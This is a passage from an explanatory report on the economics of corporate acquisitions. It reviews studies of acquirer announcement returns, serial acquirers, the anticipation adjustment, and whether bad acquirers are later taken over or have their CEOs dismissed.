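More recent evidence suggests that this strategy rarely works. Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2025), in *Are Bidder-Initiated Takeovers Opportunistic?*, studied 2,968 acquisitions of listed American companies from 2000 to 2020. They read the official accounts of how each deal began and found that the acquirer had started the process in 57 percent of cases and the target in 34 percent. In most of the others, the two had started it together. An acquirer that wants to get rid of overpriced shares would choose its moment, so the signs of overpricing should be stronger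 when it made the first move. The researchers looked for them in three ways:

1. **Who accepts shares?** It should be easier to pass off overpriced shares to a target that knows little about the acquirer. In fact, acquirers were more likely to pay in shares when the target was well informed, for example because the two companies were close to each other or sold similar products. This was equally true whichever side had started the process.
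2. **Do the wrong buyers win?** Using a mathematical model of bidding, the researchers estimated how often an acquirer with overpriced shares had beaten a rival that could have created more synergy. The answer was 6.3 percent of deals that the acquirer had started and 7.4 percent of those the target had started.
3. **What happens to similar companies?** If a purchase revealed that the acquirer's industry was overpriced, the shares of its competitors should fall. They rose by 0.7 percent on average.

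Eckbo and colleagues have a different explanation for why acquirers pay in shares. An acquirer that pays cash bears the whole loss if the target is worth less than it seemed. If it pays in shares, the target's former owners bear part of the loss because they own part of the merged company. Paying in shares therefore partly insures the acquirer against this loss, and it works best when the target knows enough about the acquirer to value its shares properly.

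The first result is strong evidence against the idea that acquirers mainly pay in shares to exploit ignorant targets. The second is less relevant than it looks, because an acquirer can pay with overpriced shares without displacing a better buyer, so the practice could be more common than 6 or 7 percent. Competitors' shares may also have risen because investors hoped those companies would be the next targets, and that rise could hide a small correction for overpricing.

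The two studies may both be broadly right, because they cover different periods. Savor and Lu's sample includes the whole boom of the late 1990s, when some acquirers' shares were greatly overpriced and many acquirers paid in shares. Eckbo and colleagues' sample begins near the end of the boom. Overpricing is a serious explanation for a fall in the share price of a company like AOL in 2000, but it is a weak default explanation when an acquirer's share price falls today.

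### Telling the explanations apart

The table sets out what each motive predicts.

| Motive | Acquirer's announcement return | The two firms' combined gain | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | Positive, unless the premium takes all the gain | Positive, with more for the target when it is larger | Profits improve after the merger |
| Empire-building | Negative, unless investors had feared worse | Often negative, with more for the target when the loss is larger | The company has idle cash and few good projects, and the board makes up the CEO's losses |
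| Hubris | Negative, unless synergy exceeds the overpayment | Near zero without synergy, whatever the target gains | The CEO keeps a lot of personal wealth in the company's shares |
| Overpriced shares | Negative, because the offer exposes the overpricing | Unclear, because the acquirer's correction mixes with any synergy | The company pays in shares despite having cash, and does worse if the bid fails |

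An announcement return on its own can indicate whether investors raised or lowered their estimate of the acquirer's value. If the average return across many deals is clearly positive, investors probably didn't expect most of those acquirers to waste money, or had previously expected them to waste more. If the average is negative, it can't distinguish empire-building from hubris or overpriced shares, because all three would lead to a fall in the share price.

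Looking at cash offers helps with part of this problem, because they give investors less reason to suspect that the acquirer's shares are overpriced. Distinguishing empire-building from hubris then requires evidence about what the CEO believed. A CEO who sold personal shares shortly before a cash acquisition that investors disliked would be easier to suspect of empire-building than one who had just bought more.

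## Do serial acquirers do worse with each deal?

Announcement returns tend to fall as a company makes more acquisitions, as they would if an empire-builder kept buying after running out of good targets. But much of the fall seems to happen because investors come to expect the purchases, and the companies that buy most often show no decline once researchers allow for this. A long run of purchases is therefore weak evidence of empire-building. Bursts of deals and purchases of large listed companies are better grounds for suspicion.

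### The declining pattern

In *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?* (2002), Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller studied American companies that had bought at least five others within three years. Their sample covers 539 acquirers and 3,135 completed purchases from 1990 to 2000. The table shows the average returns over five days.

| Target | First purchase | Fifth and later purchases |
|---|---|---|
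| Listed company | −0.88% | −1.73% |
| Private company | +3.22% | +0.72% |
| Subsidiary | +3.64% | +1.57% |
| All targets | +2.74% | +0.52% |

A switch to listed targets can't explain the decline, because they made up 14 percent of the first purchases and 15 percent of the later ones. The acquirers' growth may explain part of it, because the same dollar gain is a smaller percentage return for a larger company. On average, they spent more than six times their original market value on acquisitions. But after Fuller and colleagues adjusted for the target's relative size, the form of payment and other features, returns on purchases of private companies and subsidiaries were still about 2 percentage points lower for the fifth and later deals than for the second to fourth.

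Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, followed individual CEOs who bought listed companies. The average share-price reaction to a CEO's first deal was zero, and the reaction to later deals was negative. CEOs were more likely to buy again if their earlier deals had gone well, but earlier success didn't prevent later losses. Billett and Qian think these CEOs gave themselves too much credit for their first successes and became overconfident. According to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, they believe such CEOs probably have no sinister motives and often think they are serving shareholders. On this view, the decline is a sign of hubris and gives little evidence for or against empire-building.

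### Can learning lower returns?

Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009), in *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, argue that the decline isn't evidence of hubris either. In their theoretical model, returns should fall from deal to deal even when CEOs are rational and learn from experience.

Suppose a CEO expects a first acquisition to bring $30 million of synergy but offers a premium of only $10 million because the estimate could be badly wrong. After several deals, the CEO can estimate synergies more reliably and is willing to offer a $20 million premium for a similar target. These figures are invented.

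| CEO | Premium | Chance of success | Gain if the bid succeeds | Expected gain per bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | $10 million | 20% | $20 million | $4 million |
| Experienced | $20 million | 60% | $10 million | $6 million |

A researcher who looks only at completed deals will see the gain fall by half, even though each bid is now worth more to shareholders.

Learning could also raise returns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2022) points out that an acquirer with experience of an industry can examine a target more thoroughly, judge what other offers its owners might get, and estimate its value better. All of this should help the acquirer bargain. Since learning can push returns in either direction, the trend in returns alone can't show whether acquirers learn.

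In a working paper, *Corporate serial acquisitions* (2007), the same three researchers found that returns fell from deal to deal for CEOs who were probably rational, but rose for those who were probably overconfident. If hubris caused the decline, returns should have fallen more steeply for the overconfident CEOs. Their returns may have risen because they overpaid at first, then bid less after investors reacted badly. In *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011), which covers purchases of large listed American companies, the researchers found that both kinds of CEO adjusted their bids in response to investors' reactions to their earlier deals. This is hard to reconcile with Billett and Qian's results, since CEOs who listen to investors shouldn't keep making deals that investors dislike.

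Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2013), in *Learning from repetitive acquisitions*, also study the time between deals. Experience should make the next deal quicker to prepare, while absorbing earlier purchases should delay it, so the gaps show which effect is stronger. This method doesn't need share prices, so they could use more than 300,000 deals from 1992 to 2009. They found evidence of gains from learning, especially when the same CEO stayed and successive deals were similar.

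Shorter gaps between deals could also mean that a CEO is becoming overconfident or impatient for growth, and these effects would also depend on the same CEO staying. The result for similar deals is clearer evidence of learning, because neither overconfidence nor a taste for growth should depend on the targets being alike.

### What if investors already expected the deal?

Announcement returns can shrink over a series of acquisitions even if every deal is equally good, because each acquisition makes investors more confident that another will follow. If investors think there is an 80 percent chance that a company will make a purchase that adds 1 percent to its market value, they will already have added 0.8 percent to the share price. When the company announces the purchase, the price rises by only the remaining 0.2 percent.

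Fuller and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Katherine Schipper and Rex Thompson of 55 companies that had announced acquisition programmes between 1952 and 1968. The companies' shares returned 13 percent more than expected over the year ending with the announcement, but reacted little to the individual purchases that followed. Some of the 13 percent may not have been a reaction to the programmes, since companies may be more likely to start buying others after a good year.

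When investors anticipate a deal, the return at its announcement is closer to zero. This can explain why the average return on buying private companies fell from 3.22 percent to 0.72 percent. It less easily explains why returns for the CEOs in Billett and Qian's study went from zero to negative. The share price falls only if the deal is worse than investors expected, though it may still be a good one. If investors saw an 80 percent chance of a deal worth 1 percent of the acquirer's value and the company announces one worth 0.5 percent, the price drops by 0.3 percent.

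### Four types of acquirer

Correcting for anticipation requires an estimate of how strongly investors expected each company to buy. *Solving Serial Acquirer Puzzles* (Macias, Rau and Stouraitis, 2025) makes this estimate for 55,482 acquisitions by 8,640 listed American companies from 1989 to 2018. Unlike most studies, it includes very small deals, because investors can learn from even a small purchase that a company is likely to buy again. The figures below come from the 2022 working-paper version, *Acquirer Types and M&A Puzzles*.

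For each year, they sorted the acquirers by how many purchases each had made over the previous five years, how many separate blocks these purchases fell into, and how tightly they were packed. A purchase belonged to the same block as the previous one if it came no more than 407 days later. Using a statistical clustering method, they found that the acquirers fell most naturally into four groups. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a company making a purchase one year would make another the next.

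| Type | Buying pattern | Share of acquirers | Share of deals | Median number of deals | Chance of buying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | One or two purchases | 46.4% | 10.8% | 1 | 32% |
| Occasional acquirers | Scattered purchases | 26.2% | 17.5% | 4 | 45% |
| Sprinters | Short bursts | 9.8% | 11.9% | 7 | 58% |
| Marathoners | Almost never stop | 17.5% | 59.8% | 15 | 73% |

A model that ignores these types gives every recent acquirer a 44 percent chance of buying again, which is too high for loners and much too low for marathoners. The types are also fairly stable. From one year to the next, 85 percent of marathoners stay in their category, although only 54 percent of sprinters do.

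The most active marathoners include the insurance brokers Arthur J. Gallagher and Brown & Brown, each of which made all its purchases in one unbroken block. Future marathoners were already larger and more profitable than other acquirers when they made their first purchase. Sprinters were more likely to be in overvalued industries and to buy during merger waves.

### Correcting for anticipation

Macias and colleagues calculated the value of a deal from the number of deals that investors expected. They used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the number of separate events in a period. Here, λ is the expected number of deals in the year and V is the value of each deal.

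1. Before any announcement, the share price includes λ × V for the deals that investors expect.
2. The announcement shows that there will be at least one deal, which raises the expected number to λ / (1 − e^−λ).
3. The share price rises by the increase in the expected number, multiplied by V.

Rearranging this gives

V = price change × (e^λ − 1) / λ

For a company that investors expect to make two purchases a year, close to the marathoners' average, an announcement raises the expected number from 2 to 2.31. A deal worth 1 percent of the company's value therefore raises the share price by 0.31 percent, and the researchers must multiply the announcement return by 3.2 to recover the deal's value. Investors expect a typical loner to make 0.35 purchases a year, so its multiplier is only 1.2.

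The next table compares average three-day returns before and after the adjustment. Later purchases are the second to fourth for loners, the fifth to ninth for occasional acquirers and sprinters, and the sixteenth onwards for marathoners.

| Type | First purchase | Later purchases | First purchase, adjusted | Later purchases, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | 1.38% | 1.02% | 1.47% | 1.09% |
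| Occasional acquirers | 1.22% | 0.87% | 1.38% | 0.91% |
| Sprinters | 0.86% | 0.78% | 1.02% | 0.91% |
| Marathoners | 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.53% | 1.88% |

Marathoners' unadjusted returns fell, but their adjusted returns rose. When the researchers also controlled for company size, payment and other features, they found no reliable trend in the adjusted returns, so the safer conclusion is only that these did not decline.

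For the other types, adjusted returns fell on large purchases, which Macias and colleagues define as those costing at least $1 million and at least 1 percent of the acquirer's market value. The returns fell from 1.78 to 1.20 percent for loners, from 1.57 to 0.32 percent for occasional acquirers, and from 1.20 to 0.32 percent for sprinters. On small purchases, only the loners' adjusted returns declined. The researchers suggest that disappointing large deals may be one reason these companies stop buying.

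The result for sprinters is shaky. Their unadjusted returns on large purchases rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.04 percent, so the decline appears only after the adjustment. The working paper also reports the same adjusted returns for sprinters' later purchases as for occasional acquirers' later purchases, in both the large-deal and small-deal groups, which may be a mistake.

The marathoners' result depends on the multiplier, which has a median of 2.0 for their fifth to ninth purchases and 7.2 from the sixteenth onwards. A multiplier that grows this quickly can make shrinking returns look steady. To calculate it, Macias and colleagues assume that investors expect future deals to be worth as much as the current one. To check this assumption, they let the value of future deals vary randomly around the current deal's value, and the average multiplier fell only from 3.7 to 3.1. But this check doesn't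 cover the case where investors expect a company's deals to get steadily worse.

But multiplying a return can't turn a loss into a gain. Marathoners' average unadjusted return was still slightly positive after fifteen purchases, which is firmer evidence than the adjusted 1.88 percent that investors weren't usually disappointed by the later deals.

### Unexpected acquirers

Tunyi (2021), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, also used public information to estimate how likely each company was to make a bid, then sorted 16,048 American deals from 1988 to 2017 into five groups by that likelihood. Over seven days, the least predictable acquirers gained 5.4 percent on average, and the most predictable gained 0.2 percent. The least predictable group did better in almost every year and for both listed and private targets. Tunyi estimates that investors' anticipation of their bids accounts for about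 81 percent of the decline in serial acquirers' returns.

Anticipation alone probably can't explain a gap this large. If the most predictable acquirers' deals were also worth 5.4 percent, a reaction of only 0.2 percent would mean that investors were already 96 percent sure the deals would happen. But Macias and colleagues estimate that even a marathoner that bought something last year has only a 73 percent chance of buying again this year, which would imply a reaction of about 1.5 percent. Predictable acquirers' deals probably add a smaller percentage to their value, perhaps because these companies are bigger. Tunyi adjusted for many differences between companies and deals and still found that predictable acquirers had lower returns, but the 81 percent estimate depends on those adjustments being complete.

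Tunyi also looked at companies that hadn't made a bid but whose close rivals had. Their shares rose when the rival announced its takeover, by a median of 1.5 percent for the companies most likely to bid themselves and 0.5 percent for the least likely. If investors had expected these companies to waste money on acquisitions, the shares should have fallen. The rise might have another cause, however, such as the hope that these companies would become targets.

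### Why do some acquirers keep doing well?

Some companies' announcement returns stay high from deal to deal. Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015), in *Extraordinary acquirers*, gave each acquirer its own constant in a regression. These constants explained as much of the variation in returns as all the measured features of the companies and deals combined. An acquirer at the 75th percentile had a constant more than 6 percentage points higher than one at the 25th.

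Part of that difference must be luck, because a company's average over a handful of deals is a noisy measure. A better test is whether past returns predict future ones. Golubov, Yawson and Zhang found that they did, mainly among the most successful acquirers. The success also continued when a new CEO took over, and the wider management team's characteristics didn't explain it, so the skill seems to belong to the organization.

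One possible explanation is that the acquirer has something rivals can't supply, an advantage that Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov describe in *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns*. This advantage would remain after a change of CEO. If rivals built something similar, it would fade, and returns would decline even if the managers' motives stayed the same.

Macias and colleagues add that high returns can persist only if investors don't expect the next deal. They ranked acquirers by their average return over the previous three years. Among those in the top third, occasional acquirers had an average return of 1.12 percent over the following year, compared with 0.79 percent for sprinters and 0.03 percent for marathoners. Most marathoners weren't in the top third. Yet after the adjustment, marathoners in the middle third gained an average of $19 million over the next two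 years, twice as much as those in the top third. A high announcement return may therefore be better at identifying acquirers whose deals surprise investors than those that create the most value.

Serial acquirers' returns may persist mostly in the United States. In *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?* (2025), Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro studied 49,239 deals worldwide from 2000 to 2018 and found that returns persisted in the United States, but elsewhere only in high-tech industries. They found little support for anticipation or overconfidence as the reason.

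They also found that very few serial acquirers outside the United States had persistently poor returns. One explanation they consider is that weak acquirers can more easily keep buying in the United States, where takeovers are more common. A company that keeps buying after repeated bad share-price reactions is a better candidate for empire-building than one whose returns have only shrunk.

### Which buying patterns are more suspicious?

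Morillon (2021), in *Serial acquirers and decreasing returns*, found that a company's returns fall mostly within blocks of purchases and recover when the next block begins. The decline came from acquirers that bought in quick bursts, and the most active acquirers showed no decline. Morillon found evidence that temporarily overpriced shares, managers serving their own interests, and learning were causes. Investors' anticipation of deals could produce a similar pattern, because each deal in a burst makes the next less surprising and a long pause lets expectations fall again.

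Purchases announced on the same day avoid much of this problem, because investors can't use one to anticipate the others. Fuller and colleagues found that acquirers buying two or more private companies on the same day earned an average return of 2.77 percent for all the purchases together, or at most about 1.4 percent each. The average for a single private company was 2.08 percent. Buying several companies at once therefore seems to bring less value per deal, either because the acquirer pays too much or because it finds less synergy.

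Companies may also struggle to absorb so many purchases. UC Riverside School of Business' *Slower Company Acquisition Pace Can Boost Corporate Values* (2025) describes a study of more than 5,100 acquisitions by large and mid-sized American companies from 1992 to 2012. Companies that steadily lengthened the time between deals did better than those that rushed. But they may have slowed down because they were choosing targets more carefully, and that care could explain their better results. A burst of deals can also be a sensible response to a brief opportunity, such as a temporarily high share price that makes it cheap to pay in shares.

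Very large targets are another warning sign. Macias and colleagues found that acquirers lost an average of $12.1 million, after the adjustment, on deals that cost more than $100 million and more than 30 percent of the acquirer's value. Most of these losses came from purchases of listed companies. Marathoners, the companies that buy most often, were the least likely to make such deals, which made up 2.1 percent of their purchases, compared with 10.8 percent of loners' purchases.

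The number of purchases is much weaker evidence. Macias and colleagues find it hard to believe that managers could make 100 bad acquisitions over 20 years without shareholders stepping in. But shareholders may not notice if each purchase is small. If a company worth $10 billion wasted $1 million on each of 100 purchases, it would lose $100 million, but each announcement would lower its share price by at most 0.01 percent.

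## Are firms that buy badly taken over, or their managers dismissed?

In October 1986, the financier Sir James Goldsmith tried to take over Goodyear, whose shares had fallen 10 percent in 1983 on the news that it was buying the oil company Celeron. He promised to sell the oil business and concentrate on tires. Goodyear defeated him by selling businesses outside tires itself, including much of its oil business. It also borrowed heavily to buy back about half of its shares.

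American studies of the 1980s and 1990s found that companies that received takeover bids had often made purchases that investors disliked, and that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after such purchases. These are average patterns, too weak to predict what will happen to any one company. Managers usually complete a deal even when their own company's shares fall on the news. Activist investors now oppose more deals than they did a few years ago, though in the prominent cases they mostly want a better price for the target.

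### What Goldsmith's bid changed

Mitchell argues that the bid benefited Goodyear's shareholders even though it failed. Goodyear's share price fell from $35 at the end of 1982 to $31.25 at the end of 1985, then rose to $60 by the end of 1987. These prices include movements in the wider market, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the bid.

Goodyear's long-term debt grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to $3.3 billion in 1987. Following Jensen, Mitchell thinks this debt kept the managers from repeating their mistake, because they now had to convince lenders that new projects were worthwhile. In March 1988, Goodyear announced a tire plant costing up to $500 million, and its shares rose more than 4 percent over two days.

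Mitchell also describes a study of 401 acquisitions in which investors reacted more favorably when the acquirer had more debt. Debt may have made the managers more careful, or good managers may have found it easier to borrow.

### What would a bidder gain?

In the 1960s, Robin Marris and Henry Manne argued that takeovers discipline managers. If managers waste money, the share price falls below what the company could be worth. An outsider can then buy the company, run it better and keep the difference.

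The takeover premium limits this discipline. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion under good managers, but a bad purchase has reduced its value to $9.8 billion. A bidder who must offer a 20 percent premium would pay $11.76 billion for a company worth at most $10 billion. Without synergies, the bid makes sense only if the managers have pushed the company's value below $8.33 billion, a loss of one sixth, and few acquisitions do that much damage on their own.

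A bidder that takes over an acquirer can't recover what the acquirer overpaid, because the sellers of the acquired business have that money. The bidder can profit by selling that business to someone who values it more, or by preventing further bad purchases. A bad share-price reaction should therefore attract bidders mainly when the acquired business is worth more to another owner or when investors expect the acquirer's managers to keep wasting money.

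### Do bad bidders become targets?

Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, tested the idea on 1,158 companies covered by Value Line, an investment research service. They sorted the companies by what happened to them between January 1980 and July 1988:

- **Hostile targets** faced a takeover attempt that their managers opposed. This group includes companies where an outsider bought many shares on the market to gain control, or where dissident shareholders sought control through a vote.
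- **Friendly targets** received an offer that their managers supported.
- **Non-targets** had no takeover bid or comparable upheaval.
- **Other companies** went bankrupt, restructured heavily without a bid, or had an outsider buy a large stake without seeking control. Some had paid greenmail, which means buying out a threatening shareholder at above the market price.

Mitchell and Lehn then found 401 acquisitions that 280 of these companies had announced from 1982 to 1986, counting only those that cost at least 5 percent of the acquirer's market value. The table shows the acquirers' average three-day announcement returns.

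| Group | Companies | Acquisitions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targets | 600 | 232 | +0.49% |
| Hostile targets | 228 | 70 | −1.50% |
| Friendly targets | 240 | 43 | −0.01% |
| Other companies | 90 | 56 | −0.69% |

The hostile and friendly targets together had an average return of −0.93 percent, 1.42 percentage points below the non-targets' average. Over three days, the hostile targets accounted for almost all of the targets' losses. When Mitchell and Lehn extended the window to run from five days before the announcement to 40 days after it, both kinds of target lost about 3.4 percent and non-targets gained 3.3 percent, though a window that long picks up more unrelated news.

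The researchers also checked which acquisitions the companies or their new owners had sold by July 1988. For takeover targets, they counted sales from three months before the bid onwards, including those that managers made to fight it off.

| Group | Purchases later sold | Return on those sold | Return on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targets | 9.1% | −1.66% | +0.70% |
| Hostile targets | 40.0% | −2.59% | −0.77% |
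| Friendly targets | 41.9% | +0.04% | −0.05% |
| All targets | 40.7% | −1.56% | −0.50% |

The difference between 40.7 and 9.1 percent doesn't prove that the targets had bought badly, because a takeover often leads to sales of good businesses as well as bad ones, for example to repay the money borrowed for the bid. The returns are better evidence. Hostile targets and non-targets both tended to sell the purchases that investors had disliked, so investors seem to have had some idea beforehand which purchases would not last. Mitchell reports the same pattern for friendly targets, but only in the longer windows.

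Targets had sold only two of their 113 purchases before this count began. Mitchell suggests they might have avoided a bid by selling their mistakes sooner, as some non-targets did. But a company that received an early bid had less time to sell anything first.

### How well does a bad reaction predict a bid?

Mitchell and Lehn's averages cover companies that received bids and measure the share-price reactions to those companies' earlier acquisitions. They don't show how many companies received a bid after a bad reaction, which a manager planning an acquisition would want to know.

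The study's test statistics imply that returns on individual purchases had a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, more than twice the gap in average returns between targets and non-targets. Leaving out the "other" group, targets made 33 percent of the purchases. By a rough calculation, if returns followed a bell curve in both groups, targets would have made about 40 percent of the purchases with a negative return and 25 percent of those with a positive one. Even among purchases with a return of minus 5 percent, targets would have made slightly fewer than half.

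These chances are high only because takeover bids were so common. About 40 percent of all the companies in the study received one, including 27.5 percent of the 280 that had made a large acquisition and 44.5 percent of the rest. The difference is partly because companies that were taken over early had little time to buy others, but it is no evidence that large acquisitions in general attracted bids.

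The study also can't establish why the bidders came. Goldsmith said he wanted to undo Goodyear's move into oil. In other cases, the purchase investors disliked may have been only one symptom of a badly run company, and a bidder might have come even without it.

### Does the threat of takeover matter?

Some managers may avoid bad purchases because they fear a takeover, and studies of completed purchases leave out the deals they avoided. That fear was reasonable in the 1980s. *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s* (Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) covers all 62 hostile contests from 1984 to 1986 with a purchase price of at least $50 million, and only 12 of the targets stayed independent.

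Mitchell and Jeffry Netter looked for signs that investors valued this threat. On October 13, 1987, Democrats on a US House committee agreed on a bill to remove tax deductions for much of the interest on takeover debt. Over the next three days, American shares fell 10.4 percent, while an index of world shares fell 0.6 percent. American shares rose two weeks later, when the committee's chairman offered to compromise, and again in December, when the House dropped nearly all the proposals.

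Investors probably did dislike the bill, but they may have been hoping for takeover premiums rather than for takeovers to discipline managers. The bill would also have made it more expensive to borrow for large share buybacks. The later price rises are hard to interpret because the market had crashed on October 19 and was still unusually volatile.

### Do chief executives lose their jobs?

A board can replace a chief executive without waiting for a takeover. Lehn and Zhao (2006), in *CEO Turnover after Acquisitions*, followed the CEOs behind 714 acquisitions from 1990 to 1998. Within five years, 47 percent had been replaced:

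| How the CEO was replaced | Share of all CEOs |
|---|---|
| By the company itself | 27% |
| Through a takeover of the company | 16% |
| Through bankruptcy | 4% |

Companies also replace CEOs who have done nothing wrong, so the 47 percent total does not measure punishment. More important, CEOs were more likely to lose their jobs when the acquirer's announcement return was lower. Harford and Li found that CEOs gained financially from bad mergers, and this risk offsets some of those gains.

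However, boards may be responding to the poor profits that follow a bad acquisition, rather than to the share price. The announcement return would still predict the dismissal, because investors had foreseen the poor profits.

Lehn and Zhao found that the relationship between the share-price reaction to a purchase and the CEO's dismissal did not depend on how the company was governed. It should have been stronger at companies with independent directors or a separate chairman if these made boards better at punishing bad deals. It was also about equally strong whether companies paid with cash or shares. They see this as evidence against Shleifer and Vishny's theory that managers use overpriced shares to benefit long-term owners, because owners should not want to dismiss a CEO for doing that. But a board that misunderstood the fall in the share price might dismiss such a CEO anyway.

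Wu, Ye and Wu (2011) found a similar relationship in China. CEOs were more likely to be forced out within three to five years of an acquisition if investors had reacted badly to it. Such dismissals were much more common at private companies than at state-owned ones, perhaps because private companies are more exposed to takeovers. The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because state-owned companies also differ in many other ways, including how they choose their managers.

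### Are large companies safe from discipline?

Offenberg (2009), in *Firm size and the effectiveness of the market for corporate control*, studied nearly 8,000 acquisitions from 1980 to 1999. Larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to become the target of a disciplinary takeover, meaning one that could correct the managers' bad decisions. The CEOs of larger companies were also more likely to lose their jobs after a series of poor acquisitions. These results held even though large companies are expensive to buy, which might be expected to protect their managers.

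In the abstract of an earlier version, Offenberg reports that large companies that later became takeover targets had made significantly worse acquisitions than those that did not, but that there was no such difference among small companies. This may be because a large company can waste enough money on bad acquisitions to make taking it over worthwhile, while a small company may attract bids mainly for its products or technology.

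Yet managers of the largest companies made the worst acquisitions. The greater risk of punishment evidently didn't stop them, whether because they were overconfident or because they thought the benefits of a bigger company were worth the risk.

The bidders' own results fit the theory even less well. In the same early version, *Firm size and the effectiveness of the market for corporate control* (2005), companies that attempted disciplinary takeovers lost value for their shareholders on average. Offenberg concludes that the discipline was probably a by-product of empire-building. On this account, a manager who wants a larger company buys one that has made bad acquisitions, and the target's managers lose their jobs even though nobody set out to correct their mistakes.

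### Do managers cancel deals that investors dislike?

Managers can still cancel a deal after seeing how investors react. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that the reaction predicts whether a merger will go through. The relationship was stronger when the deal was easier to cancel, as it should be if managers learn from the share price. Luo's tests indicate that investors' guesses about which deals will fail don't explain the relationship.

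Kau, Linck and Rubin (2008), in *Do Managers Listen to the Market?*, also found that firms were more likely to cancel an acquisition after their share price reacted badly to it. Managers seemed more responsive to the share price when a few investors held large stakes and when the CEO's pay depended more on it. This would make sense if some managers want to ignore investors and need a reason not to, but the researchers describe their evidence for that explanation as mixed.

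Bidders usually go ahead with a deal even when investors react badly to it. Liu and McConnell (2015), in *CEOs, Abandoned Acquisitions, and the Media*, studied 636 American bids from 1990 to 2010, each worth at least $100 million and each followed by a fall in the bidder's shares relative to the market. Bidders abandoned 121 of them, or 19 percent.

| | Abandoned bids | Completed bids |
|---|---|---|
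| Average announcement return | −8.73% | −7.55% |
| Average loss on the CEO's own shares | $51.8 million | $5.9 million |
| Median loss on the CEO's own shares | $0.50 million | $0.42 million |
| Average number of news stories | 7.5 | 4.0 |

Liu and McConnell argue that CEOs respond to investors when doing so serves their own interests. A CEO who cancels an unpopular deal may recover some personal wealth and reputation. In their models, bids were more likely to be cancelled when the CEO had lost more money, and when a larger fall in the share price came with wider or more negative press coverage. Once the models included the CEO's losses and the coverage, the fall alone no longer reliably predicted cancellation.

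The table shows that the effect of personal wealth may be smaller than the averages suggest. The median CEO lost almost as much on a completed bid as on an abandoned one, so a few very rich CEOs must account for most of the difference between the averages. One was Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who held shares and options worth $13.7 billion. Microsoft's shares fell 8.4 percent when it bid for Yahoo in 2008, and Ballmer withdrew the bid three months later. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell about as much that year when it announced it was buying Electronic Data Systems, but its CEO, Mark Hurd, who held only $26 million in shares and options, completed the deal.

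Liu and McConnell use the two bids to illustrate their theory, but Yahoo had rejected Microsoft's offer, while Electronic Data Systems had agreed to be bought. In their full sample, friendly bids were far less likely to collapse.

When bidders abandoned a deal, their shares rose by an average of 2.7 percent. The average was 5.7 percent for the third of bidders whose shares had initially fallen most, and 0.7 percent for the third whose shares had fallen least. This suggests that the initial falls were at least partly due to investors' dislike of the deals themselves. The recovery was smaller than the initial fall, perhaps because investors already partly expected the cancellation, or because the bid had permanently lowered their opinion of the company.

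A cancellation isn't always good for shareholders, since investors can be wrong about a deal.

### Does the correction still work?

The main studies of whether acquirers are later taken over, or their managers dismissed, cover acquisitions from the 1980s and 1990s. Managers now have several ways to resist, including takeover defences such as staggered boards, although Carline and Gogineni dispute that such defences lead to worse acquisitions.

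A founder with special voting shares can block a takeover bid. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 shares carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of its 190 votes. However far the share price falls after a bad acquisition, no bidder can take control without the founder's consent.

A family with a controlling stake has the same power. In 2025, the uniform company Cintas made a hostile bid for its competitor UniFirst. According to ION Analytics' *Activist campaigns at highest level this decade amid abundance of targets*, activists and large investors wanted UniFirst to negotiate, but the controlling Croatti family resisted.

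Bidders in Britain have become more aggressive again. White & Case's *The year of the bear hug* (2026) counts bear hugs, in which a bidder publicly announces proposed terms to put pressure on the target's board. There were 17 in 2024, six in 2025 and 12 in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Of the 11 announced by the end of July 2026, three became hostile bids, all from bidders that already controlled at least a quarter of the target's shares. None of the three had succeeded by the time of the count. Slaughter and May's *Takeover trends in 2026* (2026) also describes hostile tactics as prominent this year.

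Little of this looks like punishment for bad acquisitions. White & Case attributes the bear hugs to British shares being cheaper than those of foreign competitors, and to the loss of long-term domestic investors who would once have supported the board. Either could make a well-run company a target.

Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, are a more likely substitute for hostile bidders. Lazard's *Annual Review of Shareholder Activism 2025* (2026) counts a record 297 campaigns worldwide in 2025. Mergers and acquisitions were an objective in 35 percent of them, up from a five-year average of 29 percent. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counts another 184 campaigns in the first half of 2026, the busiest six months on record, and the proportion involving mergers and acquisitions rose to 40 percent.

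These totals combine campaigns for and against deals. Diligent (2026), which sells governance software and data, reports that investors opposed deals at more than 30 American companies in 2025, up from 19 in 2024. In Asia the number rose from six to 11, according to Giblin (2026) in *Occasional activists dive in when deals disappoint*.

Even when investors oppose a deal, they are often protecting the target's shareholders rather than the acquirer's. ION Analytics lists seven prominent disputes from 2025, and in all of them the pressure came from investors in the target. Most wanted a higher price or thought the company should stay independent. Core Scientific's shareholders, for example, voted down a sale to CoreWeave because they thought their company's computing facilities were worth more. Skadden (2025) likewise describes British investors opposing bids or pressing for better terms. If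 these investors win a higher price, the acquirer's shareholders are worse off.

The acquirer's own shareholders have less power to stop a purchase. In the United States, they usually get a vote only if the company issues new shares equal to at least a fifth of those it already has. An acquirer with enough cash can therefore complete an unpopular purchase without their approval. Their main remedies are to sell their shares or try to replace the directors later.

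Activists can also press a company to sell itself, which is closer to what Goldsmith threatened at Goodyear. Diligent (2026) counted 47 such demands in the United States in the first half of 2026, up almost 50 percent. This could be a modern form of takeover discipline, but the count doesn't separate companies that had bought badly from those whose shares were just cheap. To find out whether the discipline still works, researchers would have to repeat Mitchell and Lehn's comparison with recent data and include activist campaigns as well as takeover bids.

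## Does the announcement return measure whether a deal creates value?

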